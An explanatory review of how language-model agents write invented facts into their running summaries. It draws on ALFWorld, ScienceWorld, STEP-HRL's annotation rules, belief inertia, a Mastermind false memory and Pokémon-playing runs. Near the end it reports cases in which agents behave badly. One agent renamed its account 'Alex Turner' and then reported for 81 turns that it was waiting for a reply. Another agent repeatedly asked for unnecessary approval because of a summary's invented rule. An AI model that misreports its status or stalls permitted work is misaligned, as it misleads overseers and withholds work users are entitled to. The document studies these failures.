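# Preventing invented facts in the running summaries of language-model agents

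## How an agent acts from a running summary

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task over many steps. At each step the model writes a command, an outside system called the environment executes it, and the model receives a text description of the result, called an observation. Researchers usually call the agent embodied if the task takes place somewhere like a house or a laboratory, with things to find and carry, even when the body is simulated and the model sends and receives only text.

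To choose a sensible command, the model needs to know what has happened so far. The simplest method is to show it the complete record of commands and observations every time. Many agents instead work from a running summary, a short text about the task so far that the model rewrites after each step or batch of steps. This saves a lot of space, but models sometimes write down things that did not happen. An agent whose summary wrongly lists a tomato as washed will put a dirty tomato in the fridge and fail. Text simulators are a good place to study such errors because a researcher can compare every summary with the observation it came from.

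### Two simulated worlds

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a text game built on an existing 3D household simulator. It has 120 rooms and six types of task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, or examining an object under a lamp. Every object and piece of furniture has a class name and a number, such as "tomato 1" or "countertop 2". The game engine writes its observations from templates. *StateAct* (Rozanov and Rei, 2024) gives a typical example from the task "Put a clean tomato in fridge". The agent sees the observation "On the countertop 2, you see a tomato 1" and enters the command "take tomato 1". If the command works, the next observation is "You pick up the tomato 1 from the countertop 2." If a command fails or changes nothing, which can happen because of a wrong object name, the observation is only "Nothing happens", with no reason given. The agent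 earns a reward of 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise.

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* that ALFWorld places objects at random and that the agent cannot see what a cabinet or drawer contains until it goes there. If the cabinet or drawer is closed, the agent must also open it. This is called partial observability, meaning that the agent sees only part of the environment's state at any time. Memory is therefore very important, because an agent standing in front of cabinet 4 sees the same closed door whether or not it has already searched inside.

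*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) is the laboratory counterpart. It simulates ten connected locations, including a kitchen and a workshop, and has 30 tasks drawn from the elementary school science curriculum. In one, the agent has to find out whether a metal fork conducts electricity. It wires the fork into a circuit with a battery and a bulb and issues "examine red light bulb". The observation is "a red light bulb, which is on", so the agent moves the fork to the blue box, the one for conductors, and the score reaches 1.0. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the agent earns part of the score for subgoals such as turning on a stove. Closed containers hide their contents here too. As the steps pass, heat flows between objects and plants grow or die, whether or not the agent is looking.

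### Full history or summary

Write oₜ for the observation that arrives at step t and aₜ for the command the agent then issues. An agent with the full history chooses its command like this:

aₜ ~ π( · | task, o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The symbol π stands for the policy, the rule that turns what the agent has in view into a command. Here the policy is a language model, and "~" means that the model samples its output. *ReAct* (2022), a prompting method on which many later agents build, works this way, with written thoughts between the observations and the commands. An agent with a running summary m takes two steps instead:

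mₜ = f(mₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

aₜ ~ π( · | task, mₜ)

The new summary depends on the old summary, the last action and the new observation. The command then depends on the new summary, and in some designs on the latest observation as well. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) implements the two lines as two calls to the same model, one to update its "belief state" and one to choose an action. So f is a language model writing prose rather than a fixed rule, and nothing in the equation forces that prose to agree with the new observation, oₜ.

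An agent's full history gets longer at every step, and the computation in a standard language model grows with the square of the length of its input. Software projects and scientific research can take hundreds or thousands of steps, too many for even models built for long inputs to handle well. Summaries grow much more slowly. By step 20 of the games that Lidayan and colleagues tested, the average summary was 21% as long as the full history for DeepSeek V3, 27% for DeepSeek R1 and 52% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

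Long histories also seem to distract the model. In *HiAgent*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 replace the details of each finished subgoal with a summary, and average success on five long tasks rose from 21% to 42%. HiAgent discards less than the design in the equation above, because it keeps every detail of the current subgoal in view and lets the model retrieve the full record of an earlier one. When Hu and colleagues switched that retrieval off, success fell by 10 points. These results are good evidence that old detail can distract an agent, but they give little support for discarding it permanently.

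In principle, a summary can keep everything that matters. A classical result in control theory holds that an agent can act optimally without the history if it knows its belief about the current state, meaning the exact probability of each possible state given everything observed. In ALFWorld, that belief is easy to write down. Suppose a tomato is equally likely to be in any of eight cabinets, so each has probability 1/8. If the agent opens one and finds no tomato, that cabinet's probability drops to zero and the other seven rise to 1/7. Kumar and colleagues program this update by hand. A language model writing a summary doesn't update its belief this exactly, and usually gives one version of events without probabilities.

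A model that keeps only a summary cannot reread the original history. Lidayan and colleagues tested three models on five games, including the word-guessing game Wordle, both with a summary and with the full history. In the worst cases, using the summary cut success by 50% for DeepSeek V3, 58% for R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers read the summaries and could often trace the drop to omissions or errors that later summaries had carried forward. The models did correct themselves when a new observation contradicted the summary, but sometimes they had already wasted too many turns to recover. With the full history, they could have caught the mistake earlier and worked out the right answer again from the original observations.

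Keeping the history does not make a model's notes reliable, either. In StateAct, the model writes a short line about its location and inventory at every step, with the whole history still in its context. Rozanov and Rei checked those lines with a small program that tracked the true state from the commands ALFWorld had accepted. GPT-3.5, a weak model by current standards, got 88% of them right. When a line is wrong, a StateAct agent still has the correct information in its history, unlike an agent that has only its summary.

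### STEP-HRL: three policies and one summary

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents STEP-HRL, an extreme form of the summary approach in which the model never sees its full history. The system runs in both ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. It splits the work among three policies, which are the same language model given three different prompts.

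A high-level policy sets subtasks, such as "Fill metal pot with water". A low-level policy picks the commands that carry out the current subtask. A third policy writes the running summary, which Zhen and colleagues call local progress because it covers the current subtask only. Its update equation is the general one with the subtask added:

pₜ ~ πᵖ( · | g, aₜ₋₁, oₜ, pₜ₋₁)

Here g is the current subtask and p the local progress, which starts out empty. One step of the agent then goes as follows. The environment executes the last command and returns an observation. The local-progress policy takes the old summary, that command and that observation, and writes a new summary. The low-level policy chooses the next command from the subtask, the new summary and the current observation:

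aₜ ~ πˡ( · | g, pₜ, oₜ)

Along with each command, the low-level policy also outputs True or False for whether the subtask is complete. On True, the high-level policy writes the next subtask. It works from the task description c, the list G of completed subtasks, the final summary p̂ of the subtask just ended and the observation o₀ at the start of the new one:

g_next ~ πʰ( · | c, G, p̂, o₀)

Both acting policies therefore depend on the summary. The low-level policy uses it at every step, and the high-level policy uses it each time a subtask ends. The low-level policy can compare the summary with the current observation, but it has no other record of what happened earlier in the subtask.

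Starting each subtask with an empty summary limits how far an error can spread. A false statement about a cabinet disappears when the subtask ends, unless the high-level policy carries it from the final summary into the next subtask. The list of completed subtasks is not reset in this way. Zhen and colleagues acknowledge that the low-level policy sometimes declares a subtask complete too early, and the unfinished subtask then stays on the list for the rest of the run.

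STEP-HRL keeps its input at a nearly constant size, but this saves little time on tasks as short as the ones in these simulators. On a single GPU, an ordinary full-history agent took 1.3 seconds for its first step and 1.9 seconds for its fortieth. STEP-HRL, which calls the model more often, took 1.8 and 1.6 seconds, and the two were about equal at step 20. Its average run on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks lasted about 15 steps. The argument for the design therefore depends on tasks much longer than the ones in the experiments.

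The local-progress policy was trained on example summaries. For ALFWorld, another model wrote those examples under rules that included a ban on invented facts.

### What can go wrong in a summary

A made-up run in ALFWorld's format shows the main kinds of error. The task is to put a clean tomato in the fridge. The opening observation lists the places in the kitchen, including fridge 1, sinkbasin 1, countertop 2 and several cabinets. The agent goes to fridge 1, finds it closed, then goes to countertop 2 and picks up tomato 1. Without walking to the sink, it issues the command "clean tomato 1 with sinkbasin 1", and the observation is "Nothing happens".

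| Error | Meaning | Example in the summary | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | A statement that no observation, recorded action or task text supports | "Fridge 1 is empty." | The agent saw only a closed door. |
| Inferred effect | An invented fact of one kind: a result concluded from an action that the environment did not report | "Tomato 1 is now clean." | The observation was "Nothing happens". |
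| False memory | An invented fact of another kind: a past action or observation that never occurred | "Cabinet 3 searched, no tomato." | The agent never went to cabinet 3. |
| Omission | Something observed and needed later that the summary leaves out | No mention of sinkbasin 1 | The opening observation listed it. |
| Stale statement | A statement that was once supported and that a later observation has overturned | "Tomato 1 is on countertop 2." | The agent has since picked it up. |
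| Renamed object | An object or place under a different name from the environment's | "Tomato 1 came from the kitchen counter." | The environment's name is countertop 2. |

The inferred effect is probably the most damaging of these errors, because the agent will carry a dirty tomato to the fridge and receive a reward of 0 without learning why. A human reader would understand the renamed object, but the command "go to kitchen counter" fails, and the response "Nothing happens" doesn't show the agent that the name was the problem. Lidayan and colleagues name false memories as one of the two main causes of the errors they found, along with faulty reasoning about a new observation.

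A statement in the summary is invented if the record does not support it, even if it is true. An agent that writes "fridge 1 is empty" without looking inside has invented that fact, even if the fridge is empty. A checker tests support by comparing the summary with the record, and tests truth by comparing it with the simulator's hidden state. Research on summarising documents also separates support from truth. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of such summaries, gives the example of a passage which claims that water has a smell. A summary of that passage that calls water odourless is true but still a hallucination, because it departs from its source.

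A statement can also be supported but false. In ScienceWorld, an agent may measure water in a hot furnace at 50°C and write down that the water is at 50°C. A few steps later, the latest reading still supports that statement, but the water has become hotter.

Some researchers accept unsupported statements in summaries if they are true. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that much of the content summarising models add is correct and can give readers useful background. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) defends such additions if they are factual and improve the summary. That is reasonable for a news article, where the background knowledge concerns the same world as the article, but a simulated kitchen is different because the simulator sets up many of its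 details afresh for each task.

A ScienceWorld run that Zhen and colleagues print in full shows the difference. The agent has to boil water. It puts a metal pot in the sink and issues "activate sink", and the observation is "The sink is now activated." The new summary reads "The metal pot is now filled with water in the sink." No observation has mentioned water in the pot, so this is an inferred effect. It is correct, as the agent learns three commands later when it focuses on the substance in the pot and the observation names water. Soon afterwards the agent puts the pot on the stove and issues "activate stove". Ordinary knowledge of kitchens supports "the water is now heating" as well as it supported the full pot, but that inference would be false because the stove is broken.

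## How unobserved facts enter a summary and stay there

The ScienceWorld agent wrote that its pot was full because running water normally fills a pot. Summaries can also go wrong in other ways. In the tomato run, the model writes its next update from the old summary, the command "clean tomato 1 with sinkbasin 1" and the observation "Nothing happens". It may ignore the observation and write that the tomato is clean. It may use the observation but reason badly from it, concluding that the sink is broken when the agent is only standing too far away. Or it may add an earlier event that never happened, such as a search of cabinet 3. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) sorts agent errors similarly, with separate classes for perception, reasoning and memorization.

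### Expectations that outlast the observation

Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, studied ALFWorld agents that receive an observation and then reason as if they had not. In their example, an agent sees a knife on a countertop, writes "I still need to find a knife" and searches for one. They call this observational neglect and found it to be the main kind of failure in unsuccessful runs, for both prompted and trained agents.

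To find out when the mistake begins, they stopped the agent at chosen points and asked it a yes–no question about the environment, such as "Is the key currently in the box?" They then read the model's logits for "yes" and "no". A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next word before it turns the scores into probabilities. With h for the agent's history and q for the question, the model's lean towards "yes" is:

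s(h, q) = logit of "yes" − logit of "no"

Some questions attract a "yes" whatever the history contains, so the researchers subtract the same difference measured with no history at all. They then multiply by y, which is +1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no:

A = y × [s(h, q) − s(no history, q)]

A is positive when the history shifts the model towards the true answer and negative when it shifts the model away from it. For example, if the true answer is no, and "yes" scores 3 points above "no" with the history and 1 point above it without, then A = −1 × (3 − 1) = −2.

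Wang, Leong and colleagues collected 100 cases of neglect from two kinds of ALFWorld agent, one trained on example runs and the other by reinforcement learning, and measured A at three stages. Before the agent issued its command, A was close to zero, so the model had no strong lean either way. After the command, but before any result came back, A was strongly negative. The observation then raised it only slightly, leaving it below zero. The researchers call this belief inertia.

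The researchers also added a description of the true state to the end of the history. A became positive, and the agents completed markedly more of the tasks. This result led the researchers to a remedy called Estimate-Verify-Update, in which the agent writes down what it expects and compares that with what it observes.

The researchers had picked cases in which the agent neglected the observation, so the measurement after the observation was almost certain to show a wrong lean. For the same reason, the 100 cases cannot show how common neglect is. The measurement before the observation is more informative, because it shows the wrong lean appearing before there was anything to misread. The agents' success when given the true state shows that they could use the right information once they had it in plain words. It is unclear how much of the gain came from correcting a false expectation and how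 much from repeating the key fact.

These agents could also see their full history. If an agent with only a running summary writes "Tomato 1 is now clean" after the observation "Nothing happens", its next update starts from the claim that the tomato is clean, and the agent can no longer see the observation.

### Faulty reasoning and false memories

ALFWorld's observations are easy to interpret. Feedback in a guessing game is just as short, but the model has to work out what it implies. Lidayan and colleagues give an example in which Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, was early in its training and had to guess a lock combination of three different digits. It guessed 0, 1, 2 and was told that 0 is in the combination but not in position 1, and that 1 and 2 are not in the combination. Its new summary correctly placed 0 in position 2 or 3, but also stated that position 1 "can be '1' or '2'", the two digits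 the feedback had just ruled out.

Larger models made subtler mistakes of the same kind. For instance, some assumed that a secret code could not repeat a digit, although the rules allowed it.

The clearest false memory in the study comes from DeepSeek R1 playing Mastermind. The player has twelve guesses to find a four-digit code. After each guess, the player learns the number of exact matches (correct digits in the correct position) and partial matches (correct digits in the wrong position). The secret code was 4518. By step 5, R1 had ruled out 0, 6 and 9 in its summary and listed twelve possible codes. Each began with 45, followed by one digit from 1, 2 and 3 and one from 7 and 8, in either order.

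R1 guessed 4517, and the feedback was three exact matches and no partial ones. The code must therefore differ from 4517 in exactly one position. Three of the twelve codes do: 4518, 4527 and 4537. A correct update would have kept all three.

In its reasoning, however, R1 relied on feedback to a guess it had never made. It concluded that the last digit must be 7, which left 4527 and 4537 as candidates, and the true code disappeared from the summary. R1 also listed 1 and 8 as excluded digits, although the secret code contains both.

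The reasoning is sound apart from the false memory. If 7 were the last digit, then 4, 5 and 7 would be the three exact matches and 1 would be wrong. R1 could not check that memory, because the old summary listed excluded digits and possible codes but none of the earlier guesses or their feedback.

If R1 guesses 4527, the feedback will be two exact matches and no partial ones, which is inconsistent with both codes it still considers possible. R1 could then detect that its summary contains an error, but it would have no record it could use to locate the error.

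### How much the errors cost

The Mastermind game was one of 200 tasks that Lidayan and colleagues gave each model, 40 in each of five environments. In Wordle and Mastermind, the agent guesses a secret word or code and gets exact feedback on each guess. In Twenty Questions and Guess My City, it tries to identify an object or a city by asking questions. In Customer Service, it tries to find out what is wrong with a customer's device or car. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, gave the answers in the last three environments.

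The drops in success described earlier, up to 58% for R1, are each model's worst result across the five environments. Each environment has 40 tasks, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, and some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. All three models first came out in late 2024 or early 2025, and current models may do better.

The researchers also tested agents that wrote summaries but kept the full history. When the summary-only agents did much worse than the full-history agents, they generally also did worse than the agents that had both. The damage therefore seems to come mainly from losing the history rather than from the extra work of writing summaries. R1's reasoning suggests why. When it had the history, it often ignored its own summary and worked everything out again from the original guesses. This took more computation, but a mistake in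 one summary did not necessarily carry over to the next turn.

The researchers did not measure how much of the drop came from invented facts and how much from omissions or wrong updates. Errors were most common in Wordle and Mastermind, where updates require the most reasoning.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest drop, and in the two question games it copied every answer into its summary word for word. The copying may not explain the smaller drop, because in Twenty Questions Gemini did not do significantly better than R1, which kept a compact summary. Copying also preserves any errors in the answers. In one game the object was a waistcoat, and after 15 questions Gemini's list of facts included "It has short sleeves." Since Gemini was copying, the mistake probably came from GPT-4o-mini. If so, Gemini did not invent the false statement, and comparing the summary with the record would not have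 caught it.

### Why an error stays

Even a low error rate adds up over a long run. Suppose, for illustration, that each update has a 1% chance of putting an invented fact into a clean summary. The chance that a summary stays clean through 50 updates is then 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so about 39% of 50-update runs would contain at least one invented fact.

Now suppose that at each step a contaminated summary has a probability r = 0.05 of becoming clean again, for example because a new observation exposes the error. If xₜ is the share of runs with a contaminated summary at step t, then:

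xₜ₊₁ = (1 − r)xₜ + p(1 − xₜ)

The share rises until new errors and corrections balance, which happens at:

x = p / (p + r) = 0.01 / 0.06 = 1/6

Only one update in a hundred introduces an error, but each error lasts 20 steps on average, so in the long run about one sixth of all steps start from a contaminated summary. In a run that starts with a clean summary, this share rises gradually and averages about 12% over the first 50 steps.

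Halving p and doubling r each lower the long-run share from 1/6 to 1/11. But halving p also reduces the share of 50-step runs that ever contain an invented fact from 39% to 22%, while doubling r leaves it at 39%. Prevention therefore helps more than correction in tasks where the agent cannot undo a wrong action. Emptying the summary every five steps, much as STEP-HRL does after each subtask, would bring the average share down to about 3%.

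The toy model assumes that p and r never change, that each update is independent of the earlier ones, and that a single correction removes everything false. Real agents don't always fit these assumptions. For example, whether an agent corrects an error depends on where it goes next. The false entry "Fridge 1 is empty" lasts only until the agent opens the fridge, which it has to do anyway to put the tomato inside. But an agent that reads the false entry "Cabinet 3 searched, no tomato" has a reason to stay away from cabinet 3, the one place where it could discover the mistake.

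One error can also make the next more likely. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, describe this mathematically. They measure how far an agent's belief b is from the truth by:

Ψ = −log b(s*)

Here b(s*) is the probability the agent gives to the true state s*. Ψ is zero when the agent is certain of the truth and grows as the agent considers the truth less likely. The researchers assume that, beyond some threshold, the error a language model adds in one update grows at least in proportion to Ψ. They then prove that an agent that has drifted far enough from the truth stops making progress on average, which they call a belief trap. When they tested the assumption on one task with two Qwen2.5 models, of 7 and 32 billion parameters, the errors grew with Ψ. For such agents the toy model is too optimistic, because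 p would rise and r would fall after the first error.

The Mastermind summary is an extreme case because it gave the true code zero probability, which makes Ψ infinite. Exact probability updates cannot repair this. They multiply each state's old probability by how well that state fits the new observation, so a probability of zero stays zero. A language model can recover because it can rewrite its summary freely, and the models in the ABBEL study did correct themselves when an observation contradicted what they had written.

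Agents often miss the contradiction, though. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the original error in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The error typically entered after 18% of the run. In 72% of the runs, some message or observation contradicted it before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the evidence. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but the response never removed the false state.

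The same paper describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, although two observations had contained evidence of the mistake.

A language model, Claude, did the annotation behind these figures. Many of the original errors were bad decisions rather than invented facts, and not all the systems worked from running summaries. The study also covers only failed runs. Most agents that noticed a contradiction and recovered would have succeeded, so the 88% probably overstates how often agents in general ignore such evidence.

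An error can outlast its task if the agent stores lessons for later tasks. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) found in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that false lessons shape later runs, and the agent then draws the same false lessons from those runs.

### Pokémon players misled by their notes

Runs in ALFWorld last a few dozen steps at most. In the Pokémon role-playing games, where the player explores towns and caves, solves puzzles and wins battles, a run can take more than 100,000 steps. That is far more than fits in a model's context window, so the model has to work from summaries and notes.

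*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models, covers two runs of Pokémon Blue that used software by Joel Zhang, an independent developer. Every 100 turns, a summary replaced the record of recent actions, and every 1,000 turns, the software compressed the summaries again. The model also kept a list of goals.

Sometimes false information about the game then spread through the goals and the summary, which the report calls "context poisoning". It could take a very long time to undo, and meanwhile the model pursued impossible or irrelevant goals. At one point it proposed entering and leaving a house because this might make a guard who was blocking the way move. It also adopted a "black-out" strategy, in which it let all its Pokémon faint instead of finding its way out of a place, so that the game would return it to the nearest Pokémon Center at the cost of half its money.

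One of the false beliefs came from knowledge of a different version of the game. In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard lets the player pass in exchange for a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants tea, an item that the original does not contain. Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing the original, repeatedly concluded that it needed the tea and spent many hours looking for it.

As a safeguard against such errors, the software had a second copy of Gemini review the play every 25 turns and try to point out hallucinations. This reviewer saw the same context as the player, including the false statements, and the report lists the reviewer as one of the causes of the model's fixations. The report shows that context poisoning occurs in long runs, but it doesn't count how often any of this happened.

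Anthropic's Claude models played Pokémon Red on a public livestream, using notes they wrote and edited themselves. According to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, Claude once let its Pokémon faint on purpose to escape the Mt. Moon cave. When it reappeared at a nearby Pokémon Center, it wrongly inferred that it had got through, so it deleted all its notes about the cave.

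Newer models handle their notes better but still depend on them. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Opus 4.5 could repeat almost anything once it had written down how to do it, and that it noticed sooner than earlier models when it was going in circles. But a single false statement in a note "can crater progress for days". A later post, *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up*, found that Opus 4.5 still depended on its notes after 230,000 steps.

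About half of those steps, 112,000 according to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* (May 2026), took place in one mansion where switches open and close barriers. Opus 4.5 could not work out which switch did what and kept writing its mistakes into its notes. According to a viewer's comment on the post, Opus 4.6 noted what a certain type of floor switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles, but then deleted the note while tidying up its memory.

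Opus 4.7 finally finished the game. According to the post, this was mainly because it had better vision, but also because it gave up on failing approaches more quickly. The developer had also changed the software, so the improvement does not come from the model alone. One change let Claude save screenshots, and it used one to correct itself after mistaking a Pokémon Center for a shop.

*On Getting Unstuck*, another 2026 post, describes asking Opus 4.7 what its various struggles with the game had in common. The model answered that it had written down false beliefs and then acted as though they were true. Opus 4.7 probably has no memory of those runs, so its answer is weak evidence by itself, but it matches what viewers saw.

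In July 2026 the blogger qingze published complete logs of a run with a newer model, Claude Fable 5, in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. In this setup, the model sees the current screenshot and its own notes, and a summary replaces the recent history every 20 turns. In an earlier test of the same setup, a small model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes and followed that note over the live screen for more than 1,800 turns, until qingze gave up on the run. Afterward, qingze added a line to the instructions saying that the notes are past guesses and may be wrong.

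Fable 5 did much better, winning the first gym badge in a Chinese translation of Pokémon FireRed in 1,785 turns. But by turn 78 its notes already correctly named the Pokémon the player's rival would choose and mentioned "Oak's Parcel", an item that did not appear in the game until turn 219. The notes were true, but Fable 5 had observed nothing that supported them. Its instructions had told it to trust only the screen and its notes, and not to rely on memorized knowledge of Pokémon games. In Pokémon Crystal, which it seemed to know in less detail, the same model failed to get past one early route in 763 turns. This is only one run of each game, but the difference fits qingze's explanation that Fable 5 was playing FireRed largely from memory.

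## Prompt rules against invented facts

A general instruction not to rely on memorized knowledge didn't keep Oak's Parcel out of Fable 5's notes. Zhen and colleagues used much more detailed rules for STEP-HRL's summaries in ALFWorld. Their prompt bans invented facts in general and specifies what a summary may contain during each kind of subtask.

These rules are part of the annotation prompt given to a DeepSeek model, which wrote example summaries to train the agent. The agent itself never receives the rules. The DeepSeek model worked on recorded expert runs. At each step, it received the current subtask, the previous summary, the latest command and the resulting observation, and wrote the new summary.

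### The general ban

The central rule is "Do NOT infer properties, conditions, or failures unless explicitly stated." Suppose the agent enters "clean tomato 1 with sinkbasin 1" and sees "Nothing happens". The summary may include that nothing happened, but not that the tomato is clean (an inferred property) or that the tap is broken (an inferred condition). The rule also forbids inferred failures, such as "the search for the tomato failed" when the agent has only reached a closed door.

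The rule doesn't specify where a fact must be stated. The previous summary is one of the model's four inputs, so anything in it arguably counts as explicitly stated. If an earlier update wrongly said that tomato 1 was clean, the next update can repeat the error without inferring anything. The rule can therefore keep an invented fact out of the summary, but it does little to remove one that is already there. A stricter rule could require every statement to trace back to an observation, but the annotating model sees only the latest observation, so it couldn't check statements based on earlier ones.

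Another general rule requires the model to copy object and place names exactly. The prompt then gives one set of rules for searches, which are subtasks that begin with "Locate and pick up" or "Locate and use", and another for all other subtasks, such as cleaning, heating or placing an object. This makes sense because a searching agent has to remember which places it has ruled out. An agent carrying a tomato to the sink needs this information less, and each extra statement about where things are could be wrong.

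### Searches and the Checked list

During a search, the summary consists of a sentence about progress and a list of searched places, such as "[Checked: countertop 1, cabinet 1]". The model must keep every place already on the list, because an omission could send the agent back to a cabinet it has already searched. The model may add the current place only if the agent has searched there and confirmed that the target is absent. This condition prevents the summary from recording searches that never took place.

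The following run is a constructed example in ALFWorld's format. The task is to put a clean mug in the coffee machine, and the first subtask is "Locate and pick up mug".

| Step | Command and observation | Summary without the rules | Summary under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to countertop 1: "On the countertop 1, you see a cup 1 and a knife 1." | Countertop 1 searched, no mug. Mugs are kept in the cabinets. | No mug so far; other places are unchecked. [Checked: countertop 1] |
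| 2 | go to cabinet 1: "The cabinet 1 is closed." | Countertop 1 and cabinet 1 searched, no mug. | The door here is closed and the inside is unchecked. [Checked: countertop 1] |
| 3 | open cabinet 1: "You open the cabinet 1. In it, you see a bowl 1." | Countertop 1 and cabinet 1 searched, no mug. The mug must be in cabinet 2. | Opened the door, saw no mug; unchecked places remain. [Checked: countertop 1, cabinet 1] |
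| 4 | go to cabinet 2: "The cabinet 2 is closed." | Countertop 1, cabinet 1 and cabinet 2 searched, no mug. | Now facing a closed door with unchecked space behind it. [Checked: countertop 1, cabinet 1] |
| 5 | open cabinet 2: "You open the cabinet 2. In it, you see a mug 1." | Found a clean mug in cabinet 2. | Found mug 1 in cabinet 2. [Checked: countertop 1, cabinet 1] |
| 6 | take mug 1 from cabinet 2: "You pick up the mug 1 from the cabinet 2." | Holding the clean mug, ready for the coffee machine. | The agent has picked up mug 1. [Checked: countertop 1, cabinet 1] |

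The worst error is at step 4, where the summary without the rules lists cabinet 2 as searched, although the agent has only reached its closed door. An agent acting from that summary would walk away from the mug and have no reason to come back. The run in the table continues anyway because it is a recording, like the expert runs that the DeepSeek model annotated. A bad summary could not change those runs, but it would have become a bad training example.

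At step 3, "The mug must be in cabinet 2" is an invented fact that happens to be true. At step 5, no observation has described the mug as clean. An agent that believed it was clean would skip the sink, put a dirty mug in the coffee machine and earn a reward of 0.

Countertop 1 goes on the list as soon as the agent arrives, because the agent can immediately see what is on an open surface. This is an interpretation, since the prompt doesn't define a search action. Cabinet 2 never goes on the list, because the mug was there. Another rule ends the search once the agent has found or picked up the target.

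Because the model must keep all old entries, a wrong one stays until the subtask ends. In the toy model from the previous section, r, the chance of correction at each step, is therefore zero. If each update had a 1% chance of adding a false entry, about 10% of ten-step searches would end with at least one. Keeping correct entries is safe in ALFWorld, where objects stay put unless the agent moves them. In a home with people, someone could put a mug in a cabinet the agent had already checked, and the agent would then be relying on an outdated entry.

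The prompt also has a rule for tasks that need two objects of the same kind. If the subtask is to find a new mug "except mug 1", any mug with a different number completes it. This stops the agent from counting the mug it has already delivered. STEP-HRL with Llama-3-8B completed every unfamiliar ALFWorld task of the other five types, but only 14 of the 17 two-object tasks. One possible reason is that each subtask starts with an empty summary, so the low-level policy can't use the Checked list from the first search during the second.

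### Cleaning, heating and placing

For all other subtasks, the summary may describe only "the executed operation or its direct state change". If the agent cleans the mug and the environment confirms it, the summary can include that mug 1 is clean, but not that the coffee machine is empty and ready for it. The ScienceWorld summary that described a pot as full after "activate sink" would also break this rule, because the only direct change was that the sink turned on. Zhen and colleagues used different prompts for ScienceWorld, one for each category of task.

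However, the wording doesn't require the environment to report the state change. The direct effect of a cleaning command is a clean mug, so a model could write "mug 1 is now clean" even after the environment responds "Nothing happens". Only the general ban prevents this. The phrase "direct state change reported in the observation" would have added this requirement.

Several other rules limit what these summaries can mention. The model may name an object only if the current command contains it, and may not say or imply that any object is present, absent or inside something. These rules block invented locations, but they also cause omissions. If the agent passes mug 2 on its way to put down mug 1, the summary can't record where mug 2 is, even if finding a second mug is the next subtask.

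### Rules that work against each other

The prompt also tells the model to assume that the target object is available "by definition of the subtask", even if the current observation doesn't mention it. This helps because an observation at the sink lists what is in the sink but not what the agent is carrying. Without the assumption, the model might write that the mug was missing when the agent was holding it.

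The assumption is safe in the expert runs, where the agent picked up the mug before going to the sink, but less safe for the trained agent, which sometimes declares a subtask complete too early. For example, it might find the mug, declare the search complete without picking it up, and go to the sink, where the cleaning command returns "Nothing happens". An agent that has learned the rules well will still treat the mug as available, and its summary won't mention that the mug might be missing. It could then repeat the command until it reaches the 50-step limit.

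During searches, the model may not repeat more than three consecutive words from the previous summary, presumably to stop it from copying an old sentence without updating it. But "cabinet 2 is closed" is four words long, so the model has to rephrase it even if it is still accurate. Each rephrasing could change the meaning. For example, "closed" could become "shut" and then "locked", even though the model never observed that the cabinet was locked. The model also has to copy the Checked list in full, so the limit can't apply to that list, but the prompt doesn't include this exception.

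After an unsuccessful search step, the sentence must contain the word "unchecked" and imply whether doors are open or closed, without naming any unchecked place. A countertop has no door, so the summary at step 1 of the mug example can't follow this rule without inventing a door. The summary at step 2 can't name cabinet 1 as the closed place. The low-level policy still gets the name from the current observation, but if the agent leaves without opening the cabinet, the summary won't record which door it left closed.

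The hardest rule to judge is the one against explaining a lack of progress by "unmet conditions or missing objects", which applies to all subtasks except searches. It could do harm in cases like the ScienceWorld run with the broken stove. The environment reported that the stove appeared broken, the summary recorded this, and the high-level policy then sent the agent to heat the water at the foundry. If the summary had said only that the agent had tried to activate the stove, the high-level policy might have sent it back to try again. The general ban permits the statement about the stove because it was explicit in the observation, but the narrower rule could still remove it. The rule does less harm in ALFWorld, where "Nothing happens" never comes with a reason.

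Hu and colleagues take the opposite approach in HiAgent, instructing the model to include an analysis in its summary if the agent took no valid actions. The model can also look for the cause in the full record, which a STEP-HRL agent doesn't have.

Guessed explanations can do harm, though. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) studied agents that work with their full history until a set point, then write a summary and continue from the summary alone. One agent asked for permission to publish to "release notes for version 4.2", which was the wrong name, and the environment rejected the request. The agent then wrote in its summary that it needed explicit approval to publish the release notes, probably from the document's owner or someone more senior. In fact, it could publish to "release-notes" without approval.

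Chu restarted the agent four times from that summary, and each time it asked for unnecessary confirmation. It did the same in all four runs after Chu replaced the false statement with neutral filler. Once the summary said that publishing needed no approval, the agent stopped asking. In this case, the agent needed the correct information, and removing the invented explanation was not enough.

### Rules in other prompts

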